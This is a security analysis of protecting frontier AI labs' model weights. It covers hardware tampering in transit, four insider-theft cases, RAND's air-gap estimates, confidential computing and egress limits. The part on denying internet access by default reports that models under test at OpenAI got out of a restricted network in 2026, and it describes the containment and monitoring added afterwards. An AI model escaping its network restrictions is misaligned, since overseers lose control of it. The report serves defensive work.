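To tamper with hardware in transit, an attacker has to know which parcel is going to the target. After the 2014 revelations about NSA interception, Cisco shipped some equipment to addresses unconnected with the customer (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). Cisco's John Stewart, quoted on MacSurfer, conceded that a dedicated team with enough time becomes more likely to succeed at least once. An AI lab could buy keyboards and network switches anonymously, but few companies order 100,000 accelerators, so a state would probably know who had ordered them.

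Sealed packaging and guarded transport protect hardware only after it is sealed, so they don't help if the factory has already altered it. The seals also have to be hard to copy, because NSA staff opened packages carefully and closed them again.

Firmware, the software built into a device, needs its own protection because an attacker can change it without touching the hardware. A device can reject firmware that lacks its maker's digital signature, but the check can have flaws. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes a flaw that remained because the fix for an earlier one was incomplete. It affected the management controller, a small computer that lets staff run a server remotely. NVIDIA warns that malware there is often difficult or impossible to detect. A signature also shows only who approved the firmware, so it would not have helped Crypto AG's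 customers.

For encrypted links, the draft SL5 standard addresses the risk of a backdoored device by placing two devices from different suppliers in series. If each has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a backdoor, and the chances are independent, there is a 1 in 400 chance that both do. The chances may not be independent, because two manufacturers can buy the same chip or answer to the same government. The draft does not require the two devices to use different components.

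Accelerators can't work in series like this. A lab could run the same model on two makers' chips and compare the answers, but it would notice a backdoor only if the test happened to include the trigger.

### What the draft SL5 standard asks of chip makers

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to write security features into their purchase contracts before the chip maker finishes the design. Each accelerator would have a built-in identity that other machines can verify, memory that the host computer can't read, and encrypted connections to other accelerators, and it would run only signed code. A later section covers this approach, known as confidential computing. Chip makers would also have to protect against tampering during design, manufacture and assembly, and pass the security requirements on to their own suppliers.

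Before accepting a delivery, the lab would test a sample to confirm that these features work. Such a test can show that an accelerator rejects unsigned code, but it cannot rule out a hidden circuit. The draft therefore adds physical inspection by X-ray, material analysis and electrical tests. But it also states that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection.

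It calls for several suppliers where the market allows. A US government programme that certifies trusted chip factories might help with some components, but private companies can use it only for government contracts. Chip makers need years to design the security features, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their target of 2028 or 2029.

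## How have insiders taken secrets out of accredited facilities?

Insiders' jobs already give them access to the building and the network, so they don't need malware, an antenna or a tampered server. Between the late 1990s and 2023, four Americans with security clearances used this access to take secrets out on discs, other removable media and paper, one of them for nearly 20 years. A frontier model's weights are too large to photograph or memorise, so an insider would need a drive or a network connection to steal them, but they could memorise the ideas behind the model.

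### Chelsea Manning

Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, worked in a temporary SCIF with access to SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network. *US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (O'Brien, 2013) transcribes the account she gave in court. Analysts made backups because the computers often crashed, and Manning copied two databases of battlefield reports onto a rewritable disc. The Iraq database alone held more than 380,000 records (U.S. Army, 2011), but both databases fitted on one disc after compression. She kept the disc openly in the conference room. On January 8, 2010, she put it in her pocket, took it to her quarters after work, copied it to her own laptop and brought it back at the start of a later shift.

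Over the next few months she carried out more discs. Without permission, she also installed Wget, a free program that copies files in bulk, and used it to download about 250,000 diplomatic cables. *United States v. Manning*, the appeals court's ruling on FindLaw, quotes an online chat in which she wrote that her colleagues constantly carried unmarked discs and music in and out. She suggested that she had brought in discs labelled as music and replaced the songs with secret files. Nobody checked the contents of discs leaving the facility, and analysts could run unapproved software on the computers.

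### Edward Snowden

Snowden maintained computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii as a contractor. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began copying files in bulk in July 2012, partly with Wget, which the NSA kept on its networks for administrators. He searched other employees' personal drives and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials. He then took the files out on removable media.

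Snowden's normal work included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the copying set off no alarm. A fellow administrator noticed that his storage was unusually full, but he gave an explanation that fitted his duties. After Snowden moved to another job in 2013, he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to get more files out, though his new job gave him no reason to be there.

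The committee concluded that three fairly simple controls would have greatly reduced the theft or prevented it: disabling removable media on NSA computers that didn't need them, requiring two people for each transfer to such media, and automatically detecting bulk-copying tools. The committee strongly criticized Snowden and did not interview him, but that affects its account of his motives more than its account of the NSA's controls.

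### Harold Martin

Harold Martin worked for at least seven private companies between 1993 and 2016, which assigned him to defence and intelligence agencies. At times he held clearances up to Top Secret with access to compartmented intelligence. In his plea agreement, *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019), he admitted that since the late 1990s he had stolen paper and digital documents from secure workplaces and kept them in his home and car. They included material from the NSA, the CIA, US Cyber Command and the agency that runs US spy satellites. One document was ten days old when investigators searched his home in August 2016.

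The agreed facts do not explain how Martin got the documents past the exits, so it is hard to tell which control failed. But he did it for almost two decades while working for several agencies, which suggests that checks on what people carried out were generally weak. At sentencing, the judge acknowledged that there was no evidence Martin meant to pass the material on, according to DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019).

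### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira maintained classified computers at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. The job gave him access to JWICS, the Top Secret network, but did not require him to read the intelligence on it. He ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his work and posted what he found on Discord, an online chat platform, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. At first he typed out the text, but he reportedly worried that someone would catch him copying it at work, so around January 2023 he began taking documents home and photographing them.

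His colleagues had noticed. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) lists four incidents between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. In one, a colleague saw him writing on a sticky note while he read intelligence. Someone told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had shredded it. Supervisors twice ordered him to stop his research, but he kept his access. Three people deliberately withheld details from security officials, who might otherwise have ended the leak months earlier. Some members of the unit feared that the officials would "overreact".

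The base also had no way to monitor printing. At night a crew of three was often alone in the building, mainly to watch the air conditioning and answer the phones, and each could be unsupervised for hours. The Air National Guard later took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty, according to CBS News.

### How much they took, and for how long

| Insider | Amount taken | Time before discovery | How it ended |
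|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | More than 700,000 files | 4½ months | A hacker she had confided in reported her |
| Snowden | 1.5 million documents | 11 months | He gave documents to journalists |
| Martin | Allegedly 50 terabytes | Nearly 20 years | Investigators searched his home |
| Teixeira | Hundreds of documents | About 15 months | The FBI arrested him after his posts had spread online |

The amounts are only roughly comparable, because one file might be a short battlefield report and another a long briefing. Manning's total comes from MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014). Martin's figure is the least certain. It comes from CyberScoop's *Ex-NSA contractor pleads guilty to vast classified data leak*. Neither his plea agreement nor the prosecutors' announcement, *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office,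 District of Maryland), gives a volume beyond "a vast quantity".

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all shared what they took with people who published it or passed it around. A spy working for a foreign state would avoid that exposure, so Martin's case is probably a better guide to how long a careful insider could go undetected.

### Carrying out weights, and carrying out ideas

Most of the methods in these cases would fail with model weights. Suppose that a printed page holds 3,000 characters and that a set of weights takes up 6 terabytes:

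| Method | Ten pages on a training method | Weights as stored | Weights compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one page a second | 10 seconds | 63 years | 4 years |
| Discs of 700 megabytes | 1 | 8,600 | 540 |
| Drives of 2 terabytes | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Of these methods, only drives are practical for stealing model weights. If the 50-terabyte figure is right, Martin took home about eight times as much data as such a model contains, though he did so over two decades and some of the data may not have been classified. A model's size alone is therefore weak protection against someone who can connect a drive to a machine with access to the weights.

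A lab can keep its weights on a few servers that hardly anyone touches, which helps the defender more. The techniques behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights", exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. The RAND team found 44 ways in which such insights could leak. The experts it consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. The team also warns that employees may reveal too much by accident, in casual conversation or at a conference. None of the four cases involved accidental disclosure.

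These ideas can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained a year's progress could reach the same performance with nearly two-thirds less computing power.

The team's main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part of the secret their work requires. The agencies in these cases often did the opposite. A captain sent Manning's whole section a link to the diplomatic cables and told them to use it. Some people in Teixeira's unit thought a clearance and a JWICS account entitled them to read anything on the network. The unit also encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings.

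Compartments would be harder to accept in an AI lab, where researchers improve each other's work by discussing it. At the highest levels of protection, a lab might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect protecting insights to hurt productivity more than protecting weights. They allow that a lab might protect its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2.

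### Why vetting was not enough

All four insiders had passed government vetting. Snowden also passed a lie-detector test in 2012, after an inconclusive first attempt, and began his mass downloading within months. His last background review had not included his former supervisors at the CIA, who had repeatedly spoken to him about his conduct. Its only character references were his mother and his girlfriend. Investigators did find negative information about Teixeira, but officials granted his clearance anyway and did not tell his unit about it.

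Better investigations might have changed both outcomes. They would have been less useful against Martin, because a check at hiring can't reveal what someone will later decide to do. His Navy clearance rose to Top Secret in 1994, several years before his first known theft.

These cases can't show how well vetting works overall, because nobody knows how many thieves it has kept out. But even a low remaining risk adds up over many people. If each vetted employee has a chance *p* of stealing in any one year, the chance that at least one of *n* employees does so within *t* years is:

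chance of a theft = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in any given year. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is 39 percent if 1,000 people have access and 2.5 percent if 50 do. A lab can reduce the number of people with access much faster than it can get better at judging character, and doing so doesn't add to the months that new staff already wait for clearances.

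### What a facility can add

Guards can search people at random as they leave, but this is less likely to catch a thief who needs only one trip. If guards search one person in ten, someone who carries out documents on ten occasions has a 65 percent chance of being searched at least once, while someone who leaves once with a drive full of compressed weights has a 10 percent chance. For weights, it would be better to search everyone who leaves the few rooms where the weights could be copied to a drive. Even then, a guard may overlook a memory card or, as with Manning's discs, believe a false label.

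Disabling USB ports and disc drives would have blocked Manning and Snowden from copying files at their own desks, but it would not have stopped Teixeira, who took paper. An isolated network needs a few machines that can write to removable media, so the lab has to control those machines in some other way.

One way to stop insiders is a two-person rule, under which nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. One employee might request a copy and another approve it, or both might have to be present during the copying. A thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Snowden found several colleagues willing to lend him their credentials, so a rule that only requires a second password would be weak. The second person has to check what is being copied to the drive. Having several people on duty is not enough either, since Teixeira took secrets while working on a night crew.

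Logs record who opened, copied or printed what. They helped the NSA reconstruct Snowden's methods, but they did not stop him, because copying files in bulk was part of his job. Suspicious behaviour should be easier to define for model weights, because few people ever have a good reason to copy a complete set to a removable drive. A lab could raise an alarm every time this happens. Someone outside the employee's own team should receive the alarm, since Teixeira's colleagues had seen enough to stop him and kept most of it to themselves.

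Two of the four insiders, Snowden and Teixeira, maintained computer systems. Such staff seldom need to read the data on the systems they maintain. A lab could encrypt its weights and give the keys to other staff, so that stealing the weights would take at least two people.

These measures can take years to introduce. More than a year after Snowden's disclosures, the NSA had not finished installing two-stage controls for its system administrators. In August 2016, it had still not completed four of its planned improvements, according to the House Intelligence Committee. That month, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges or consistently secured its server racks.

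### What AI companies said in 2026

AI companies now describe insiders as a threat from the moment of hiring. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. The filing, quoted in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), also warns that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join.

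False applicants and pressure on genuine employees need different defences. A background check may not expose an applicant who uses a real person's identity, so the company has to confirm that the person it interviews is the one it has checked. Pressure on a genuine employee can begin years after any check, so the company also needs continued monitoring and a way for staff to report an approach without fearing for their jobs.

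Constantin cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. Anthropic said it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run its corporate security since August 2025. Meta compartmentalises physically by requiring even senior vice-presidents to get approval before visiting the Superintelligence Lab's building.

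The companies have said much less about how well these measures work. A useful test would be to have a trusted employee try to take a drive of dummy weights out of the building and record which control, if any, stopped the employee.

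## Which attackers does isolation stop, and how good is the evidence?

Isolation probably stops amateurs and most criminals who attack from outside, and it makes a routine state operation slower and more expensive. It doesn't reliably stop insiders or a leading state's few top-priority operations. These conclusions depend heavily on expert judgement, because the public record of breaches is a poor guide to how often isolation works.

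### What a list of breaches can prove

Agent.btz, the Moscow typewriters, Crypto AG and Snowden each show one way to get past isolation. Nobody can work out from these cases how often such attacks succeed, because no one has published how many isolated networks exist or how many attacks on them failed. If spies had breached 20 isolated networks, that would be 20 percent of 100 networks but only 0.2 percent of 10,000.

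The record is also biased in both directions. Undiscovered or unpublished breaches make isolation look better than it is. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

Isolation looks less effective than it is because some failed attacks are never recorded. A spy whose infected drive never reaches the right machine has no reason to tell anyone, and the defender may never know. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo rejected the view that nothing can stop the most capable attackers because, he said, states are known to have wanted some information and failed to get it.

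Isolation also looks less effective than it is because organisations isolate the networks they most expect spies to attack. Those networks face more determined attackers than an ordinary office does.

### What happened to connected networks

A better test is how connected government networks fared against the same kinds of attacker. Attackers broke into such networks in the United States in four well-known campaigns, with no reported breach of classified networks. Investigators linked one campaign, SolarWinds, to Russia and the other three to hackers in China.

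| Campaign | How the hackers got in | What they reached | Classified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | A contractor's stolen credentials | Background-check files on 21.5 million people | No breach reported |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A tampered software update | Nine federal agencies | The Treasury secretary said his department had seen no break-in |
| State Department email, 2023 | Login tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft key | About 60,000 emails | A spokesman said the hackers had not got into them |
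| SharePoint, 2025 | Flaws in Microsoft's document-sharing software | Hundreds of organisations, including the US nuclear weapons agency | An unnamed source knew of no loss |

The SharePoint case shows how weak such statements can be. Salem's *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* reports that three Chinese groups were exploiting the flaws by July 7, 2025. According to CPO Magazine, a spokesperson for the nuclear agency said that its parent, the Department of Energy, was "minimally impacted", and credited its security systems and its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service. The reassurance about secrets came from someone who was not authorised to speak. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) reports that no sensitive or classified information was "known" to have been compromised, which does not rule out an undetected theft.

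Three of the four methods needed a live connection to the target and would have failed against an air gap. Staff could have carried the fourth, the SolarWinds update, into an isolated network because it had the maker's valid signature. But the malware could not then have contacted its operators for instructions.

The comparison therefore suggests that isolation helps a good deal against remote hacking. Both countries had strong reasons to want the classified networks too, but the only networks they are known to have reached were the connected ones. But classified networks also have vetted staff, guards and larger security budgets, so the air gap doesn't explain the whole difference. Officials may also know of a breach and keep it secret. The Pentagon's deputy secretary did not publicly describe the 2008 Agent.btz infection until 2010.

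Isolation also doesn't protect secrets that staff put on a connected computer, since a hacker can steal them without reaching the isolated network. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) concerns classified information processed on unapproved systems at one of the nuclear agency's laboratories.

### RAND's estimates

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives the most systematic judgement of who can cross an air gap. It scores each attack method from 1 to 5 on the chance that a single operation succeeds. The table converts some of these scores into the percentages they stand for.

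| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | 0–20 | 0–20 | 20–40 | 20–40 | 60–80 |
| Side channels, such as stray radio signals | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 0–20 | 0–20 | 20–40 | 60–80 | Over 80 |
| Bribed or willing insiders | 0–20 | 0–20 | 60–80 | 60–80 | Over 80 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 0–20 | 20–40 | 60–80 | Over 80 | Over 80 |
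| A software flaw that already has a fix | 40–60 | 60–80 | 60–80 | Over 80 | Over 80 |

An amateur has roughly a 50 percent chance of exploiting a known flaw at an ordinary technology company, but at most a 20 percent chance of getting into an air-gapped network. For a routine state operation, the chance falls from over 80 percent to between 20 and 40 percent. The air gap makes much less difference to a top-priority operation. The other rows show how many attackers could try another method instead.

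These figures are for a typical company with basic security that has added the defence in question, so a well-run SCIF-grade site should do better. An attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Each score is for the most capable attacker in its class. OC3 includes insiders as well as criminal gangs, so its score for air-gapped networks may reflect the threat from employees more than the threat from outside hackers.

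The scores are for one attempt, and a state can try again. If five OC4 operations each had a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67 percent, rising to 92 percent if each had a 40 percent chance. These calculations assume the attempts are independent, but a defender who catches one attempt may block the next, and an attacker may learn from a failure.

#### How the experts reached them

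RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and experts on insider threats. They gave estimates, commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most gave feedback on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. RAND called the results a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments that could not be averaged. It disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

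The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 attackers, and about the group of methods that includes air-gapped access, side channels and wiretaps. The most important estimate here, a 60 to 80 percent chance that an OC5 attacker succeeds against an air gap, is therefore among the least certain.

Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. RAND's examples of malware communicating across an air gap include BadBIOS, which nobody has confirmed to exist. RAND's USB cases are much better documented.

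#### What has changed since 2024

In July 2026, after a workshop with 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same approach to the ideas behind AI models. They still list air-gapped networks as a possible attack route. They recommend air-gapped networks for production work on sensitive ideas at level 4, because ideas are compact enough to leak through slow channels. In 2024, RAND had recommended a completely isolated network for weights only at level 5.

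The experts in the newer study disagreed about shielding and soundproofing. Those from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether the measures were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential against state attackers. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that remain secret, or they may be used to such precautions.

RAND's low scores for side channels may also be out of date. They predate TrojPix, the much faster monitor attack of 2026. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels. Outsiders find the chips hard to study because the designs are secret.

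### What isolation costs an attacker

Nevo told 80,000 Hours that writing malware to cross an air gap is much harder than attacking a connected computer. No public source gives a price for the extra work, but a rough calculation shows its scale. Suppose a state wants documents from an isolated network and has to start from nothing:

| Extra need | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Custom tools | Eight engineers for a year at $250,000 each | $2 million |
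| An agent with access | Two officers for two years at $250,000 each a year, plus $500,000 in payments | $1.5 million |
| Undisclosed software flaws | Two at $500,000 each | $1 million |
| Waiting | 20 exchanges of commands and results, one a week | 20 weeks |

The total is $4.5 million and about five months of waiting, on top of the time needed to build the tools and recruit the agent. The salaries and the number of exchanges are guesses. The price of the flaws is within Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' range of $10,000 to $2.5 million. The true total could easily be a third of this or three times as much.

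Even so, it is more than four times the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation, less than half the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation, and a tiny fraction of an OC5 operation's budget, which can reach $1 billion. This fits the view that isolation keeps out most criminals but only slows down states.

A leading state would probably pay much less, because it already has tools and knows of undisclosed flaws from earlier operations. If it had to pay only for the agent, the extra cost would fall to $1.5 million. It would still have to wait, and it would still risk losing the agent or exposing a valuable tool.

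Difficult targets can cost far more to attack. Stuxnet's makers set up several front companies, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and the worm used at least four undisclosed flaws.

Defenders' mistakes can make all of this cheaper. Many classified networks run automatic tests for accidental connections to the internet, and one expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. It is unclear how many of these an attacker could have used, but a patient attacker may not need to build a route across the gap if they can wait for one of them. Attackers can also buy a $180 USB cable with hidden electronics that allow remote control of the computer it is plugged into. Somebody has to get the cable into the building first, and it communicates by radio, so it would have trouble working inside a shielded room.

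### Does AI make isolation weaker?

AI lowers some of these costs. In the 2026 test by Xiao and colleagues, a model built Windows exploits from published fixes for about $2,000 each, so an attacker targeting a network with old software might not need to spend $1 million on undisclosed flaws. That would cut the total from $4.5 million to about $3.5 million, or to $2.5 million if AI also halved the cost of the custom tools.

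Most of the remaining cost is the human agent, and finding software flaws doesn't reduce that. But some attackers could avoid needing an agent by infecting a drive that an employee unknowingly carries in, as GoldenJackal did. Their cost would then be about $1 million, the limit of an OC3 budget. On these assumptions, AI could make it affordable for well-funded criminals to breach an isolated network that has old software and loose rules about drives. Prompt patching and strict control of drives would restore much of the cost.

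AI might also shorten the wait. An operator needs 20 exchanges because they have to look at each result from outside the network and choose the next step. Malware with access to a capable model inside the network might make those choices itself. There is no public case of this on an isolated network, and running a large model without permission should be noticeable. An AI lab has more reason than most organisations to watch for it, because it already has the models and chips such malware would need.

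Nevo predicted in 2025, without measurements, that AI would strengthen attackers with fewer resources and that defenders would benefit more slowly because they have to test and approve new tools before using them. The exploit test supports the prediction about attackers. The prediction about defenders is especially plausible for isolated networks, because they are slow to patch. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker does, but the fixes still have to cross the air gap.

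### The routes compared

Except in the hardware row, the table below gives the lowest attacker class to which RAND assigned more than a 20 percent chance of success. RAND's score for suppliers would put hardware at OC2, but that score also covers software and services, and the experts in the 2026 study thought tampering with hardware was much harder for the two weakest classes. Force is on the list because Myanmar's military sent armed soldiers into data centres during the 2021 coup, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

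| Route | Lowest class | What it can carry out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on removable drives | OC3 | Documents and keys, or weights over many trips | Proven in use, including for sabotage (Stuxnet) |
| Stray signals read from outside | OC4 | Keys and short texts | Proven against old cipher machines, but only in laboratories against AI chips |
| Malware that transmits by radio, sound or light | No separate score | Keys and documents, or terabytes in the fastest test | Laboratory only |
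| Hidden microphones and transmitters | OC3 | Speech and typing | Proven in use (the carved seal, the Moscow typewriters) |
| Tampered hardware | OC3 | Little without a way out, but it can sabotage systems or weaken encryption | Proven in use (Crypto AG), but only in experiments for backdoored AI chips |
| Insiders | OC3 | Terabytes on a drive | Proven for documents (Manning, Snowden, Martin, Teixeira), with no public case of weights leaving an isolated network |
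| Armed break-in | OC4 | Any drive or server the intruders can carry | No public case against an isolated AI site |
| Military takeover | OC5 | Everything in the building | Proven against ordinary data centres (Myanmar) |

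## What protection does partial isolation give?

A company that sells its model over the internet cannot air-gap the machines that run it, but partial isolation can still make theft harder. The most useful measure for protecting model weights is probably an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave per unit of time. If only a few hundred employees use a model, a cap could stretch the theft of 2 terabytes of weights to about six months. A large public service sends out so much text that its cap would have to be much higher, and the same weights could leave in about 14 hours.

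| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline storage | Remote theft or deletion of keys and spare copies | Theft of whatever is in use |
| Standalone computer | Remote access to a few very sensitive files | Insiders and infected drives |
| Isolated browsing | Most attacks by malicious web pages | Secrets that staff type into a page |
| Deny-by-default access | Connections to unapproved addresses | Leaks through approved ones |
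| Confidential computing | Administrators or malware reading the weights from the host computer | Physical attack and leaks through permitted outputs |
| Egress limit | Fast theft of large files | Slow theft and theft of small files |

### Taking the most sensitive files offline

An encryption key that staff need twice a year can stay offline on a device in a safe. A lab could also move retired models to encrypted disks in a vault, along with old "checkpoints", the copies of the weights that a training run regularly saves so that it can restart after a failure. A thief needs only one copy, so this doesn't prevent the theft of a model that is also running on a server. But a clean offline copy helps against sabotage, because staff can compare it with the weights in use.

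The US federal courts took a similar approach after an apparent breach of their electronic filing system, linked to the 2020 SolarWinds campaign. From January 2021, they accepted the most sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device such as a USB drive, and stored them on standalone computers. Other sealed documents stayed on the ordinary system.

An AI lab could do the same with descriptions of its best training methods. Ten pages of text would pass through almost any egress limit in seconds, so secrets this short need a standalone computer more than model weights do. Staff would lose shared editing and search, which is tolerable for a few documents but not for a whole research programme.

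Isolated browsing is for staff who need the web. It works like the access solutions that link classified networks. The browser runs on a separate machine, which the system often wipes after each session, and the employee receives only a picture of the page. A malicious page can therefore attack only that machine, unless it also exploits a flaw in the software that sends the picture.

### Denying internet access by default

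Most office networks let a computer connect to any address that nobody has blocked. A deny-by-default network lets it connect only to addresses on an approved list, so malware usually can't reach its operator directly. It may still reach its operator through an approved service. GoldenJackal's later tools sent stolen files out through Google Drive, which many offices would approve.

In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI got out of a restricted network, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

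According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is now limiting outgoing connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, directly or through another system, except for a service that supplies stored copies of web material for specific tasks. Two independent layers enforce this, one around the isolated environment where the model's code runs and one in the wider cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network rules. Monitoring software looks for intrusions, attempts to get around the restrictions and unusually large transfers.

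OpenAI also put high-risk code in virtual machines, which separate it from the host computer, and began using its own models to test the barriers automatically. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, it also encrypted checkpoints during internal development.

These changes bring OpenAI's riskiest work closer to an air gap, but the barriers still depend on correctly configured software. OpenAI does not seem to have published test results for the new design. Adding it to a working lab delayed training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Staff also used the pause to work on the models' behaviour, so the network changes account for only part of the delay.

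### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. On an ordinary server, an administrator or malware with full control may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data in a part of the hardware that the rest of the computer can't read. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want for AI accelerators, it would work roughly like this:

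1. The accelerator records which software it started with and signs the record with a key built into the chip.
2. The lab's key server checks the signature and the software. This check is called attestation.
3. If both are correct, the server releases the key to the weights, and the accelerator decrypts them internally.
4. The accelerator encrypts its results again before the host computer can touch them.

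This would be especially useful to a lab that rents its chips, because the data centre's owner could run the machines without being able to read the model. It also helps protect the model from the lab's own administrators, who have the kind of job that Snowden and Teixeira had.

Current accelerators fall short of this design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerator too. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks, such as opening the server and attaching equipment to it, from the threats they promise to resist. This exclusion matters a good deal if the attacker is a state or a data-centre technician, so confidential computing does not replace a locked and guarded room.

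An attacker might also get data out by combining permitted operations that may each be harmless alone, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. In Ascend-CC (2024), a research design, the accelerator's firmware checks the order of tasks without relying on the main processor. Alternatively, a lab could merge many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This would not require waiting for the chip maker, but the software would probably be harder to build and maintain.

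Even perfect confidential computing would not stop a model's legitimate outputs from carrying hidden data. To guard against this, the lab has to control how much data comes out.

### How companies limit outgoing data

Model weights, unlike most secrets, are much larger than the data their owner normally needs to send out. A lab can therefore slow the theft of weights by limiting the speed of its outgoing connection. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed such limits for AI servers in 2024, and by July 2026 Guo and Tomlinson were describing rate-limited gateways as an option for high-security AI data centres.

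Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025 as one of more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them more experimental than the others, most of which follow established practice. To set the limits, staff had to find out how data left the company's systems, which also made suspicious transfers easier to detect. Security systems can block traffic when its volume looks unusual. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had broken into much of the network would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed.

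Anthropic does not seem to have published the limit itself. It did say that the 2025 controls were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, but not states that specifically target the company or insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic added a two-person rule for access to the weights. An employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically.

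The 2025 document also calls egress limits a step towards air-gapped networks, which it says might eventually be necessary. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But by October it had built prototype environments and run real work in them to measure how much productivity fell, though without physical security to match. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun putting the necessary controls into production. The October update gives no productivity figures and does not mention egress limits.

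The draft SL5 standard relies on such limits more heavily. An attacker who takes over a software limit can raise it, so Thiergart and colleagues want hardware at the boundary of each weight enclave that cannot pass outgoing data above a fixed rate. The limit should hold even if undetected malware controls every computer inside. Each lab would set the rate based on its model's size and the attackers it expects. The draft also calls for monitoring how much data leaves and regularly testing the defenses by trying to smuggle data out.

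### Working out a limit

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the lab caps outgoing data at 1 megabit per second. Copying the weights out would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

Whether the lab can live with that cap depends on how much text the model has to send. At four bytes, or 32 bits, per token:

| Use of the model | Tokens per second | Megabits per second needed | Time for 2 TB to leave at that rate |
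|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only | 10,000 | 0.32 | 579 days |
| 10,000 AI agents | 500,000 | 16 | 12 days |
| Public service | 10 million | 320 | 14 hours |

Ten thousand tokens per second is enough for about 200 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each. That rate is below the cap, so the lab could lower the cap to 0.4 megabits per second, and the theft would then take 463 days. The public service would need a cap 320 times the original.

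The row for AI agents should worry labs that plan to automate their own research, which is the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. If all the agents' text crosses the boundary, the theft takes less than two weeks. If nine-tenths of that text is reasoning that can stay inside the enclave, the agents need 1.6 megabits per second and the theft takes 116 days. The draft standard assumes that models are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and it calls for other controls where they are not.

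A 6-terabyte model would take three times as long to leave in every case.

### Compression helps both sides

The sixteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved would cut a thief's transfer time from 185 days to less than 12, or from 14 hours to 52 minutes.

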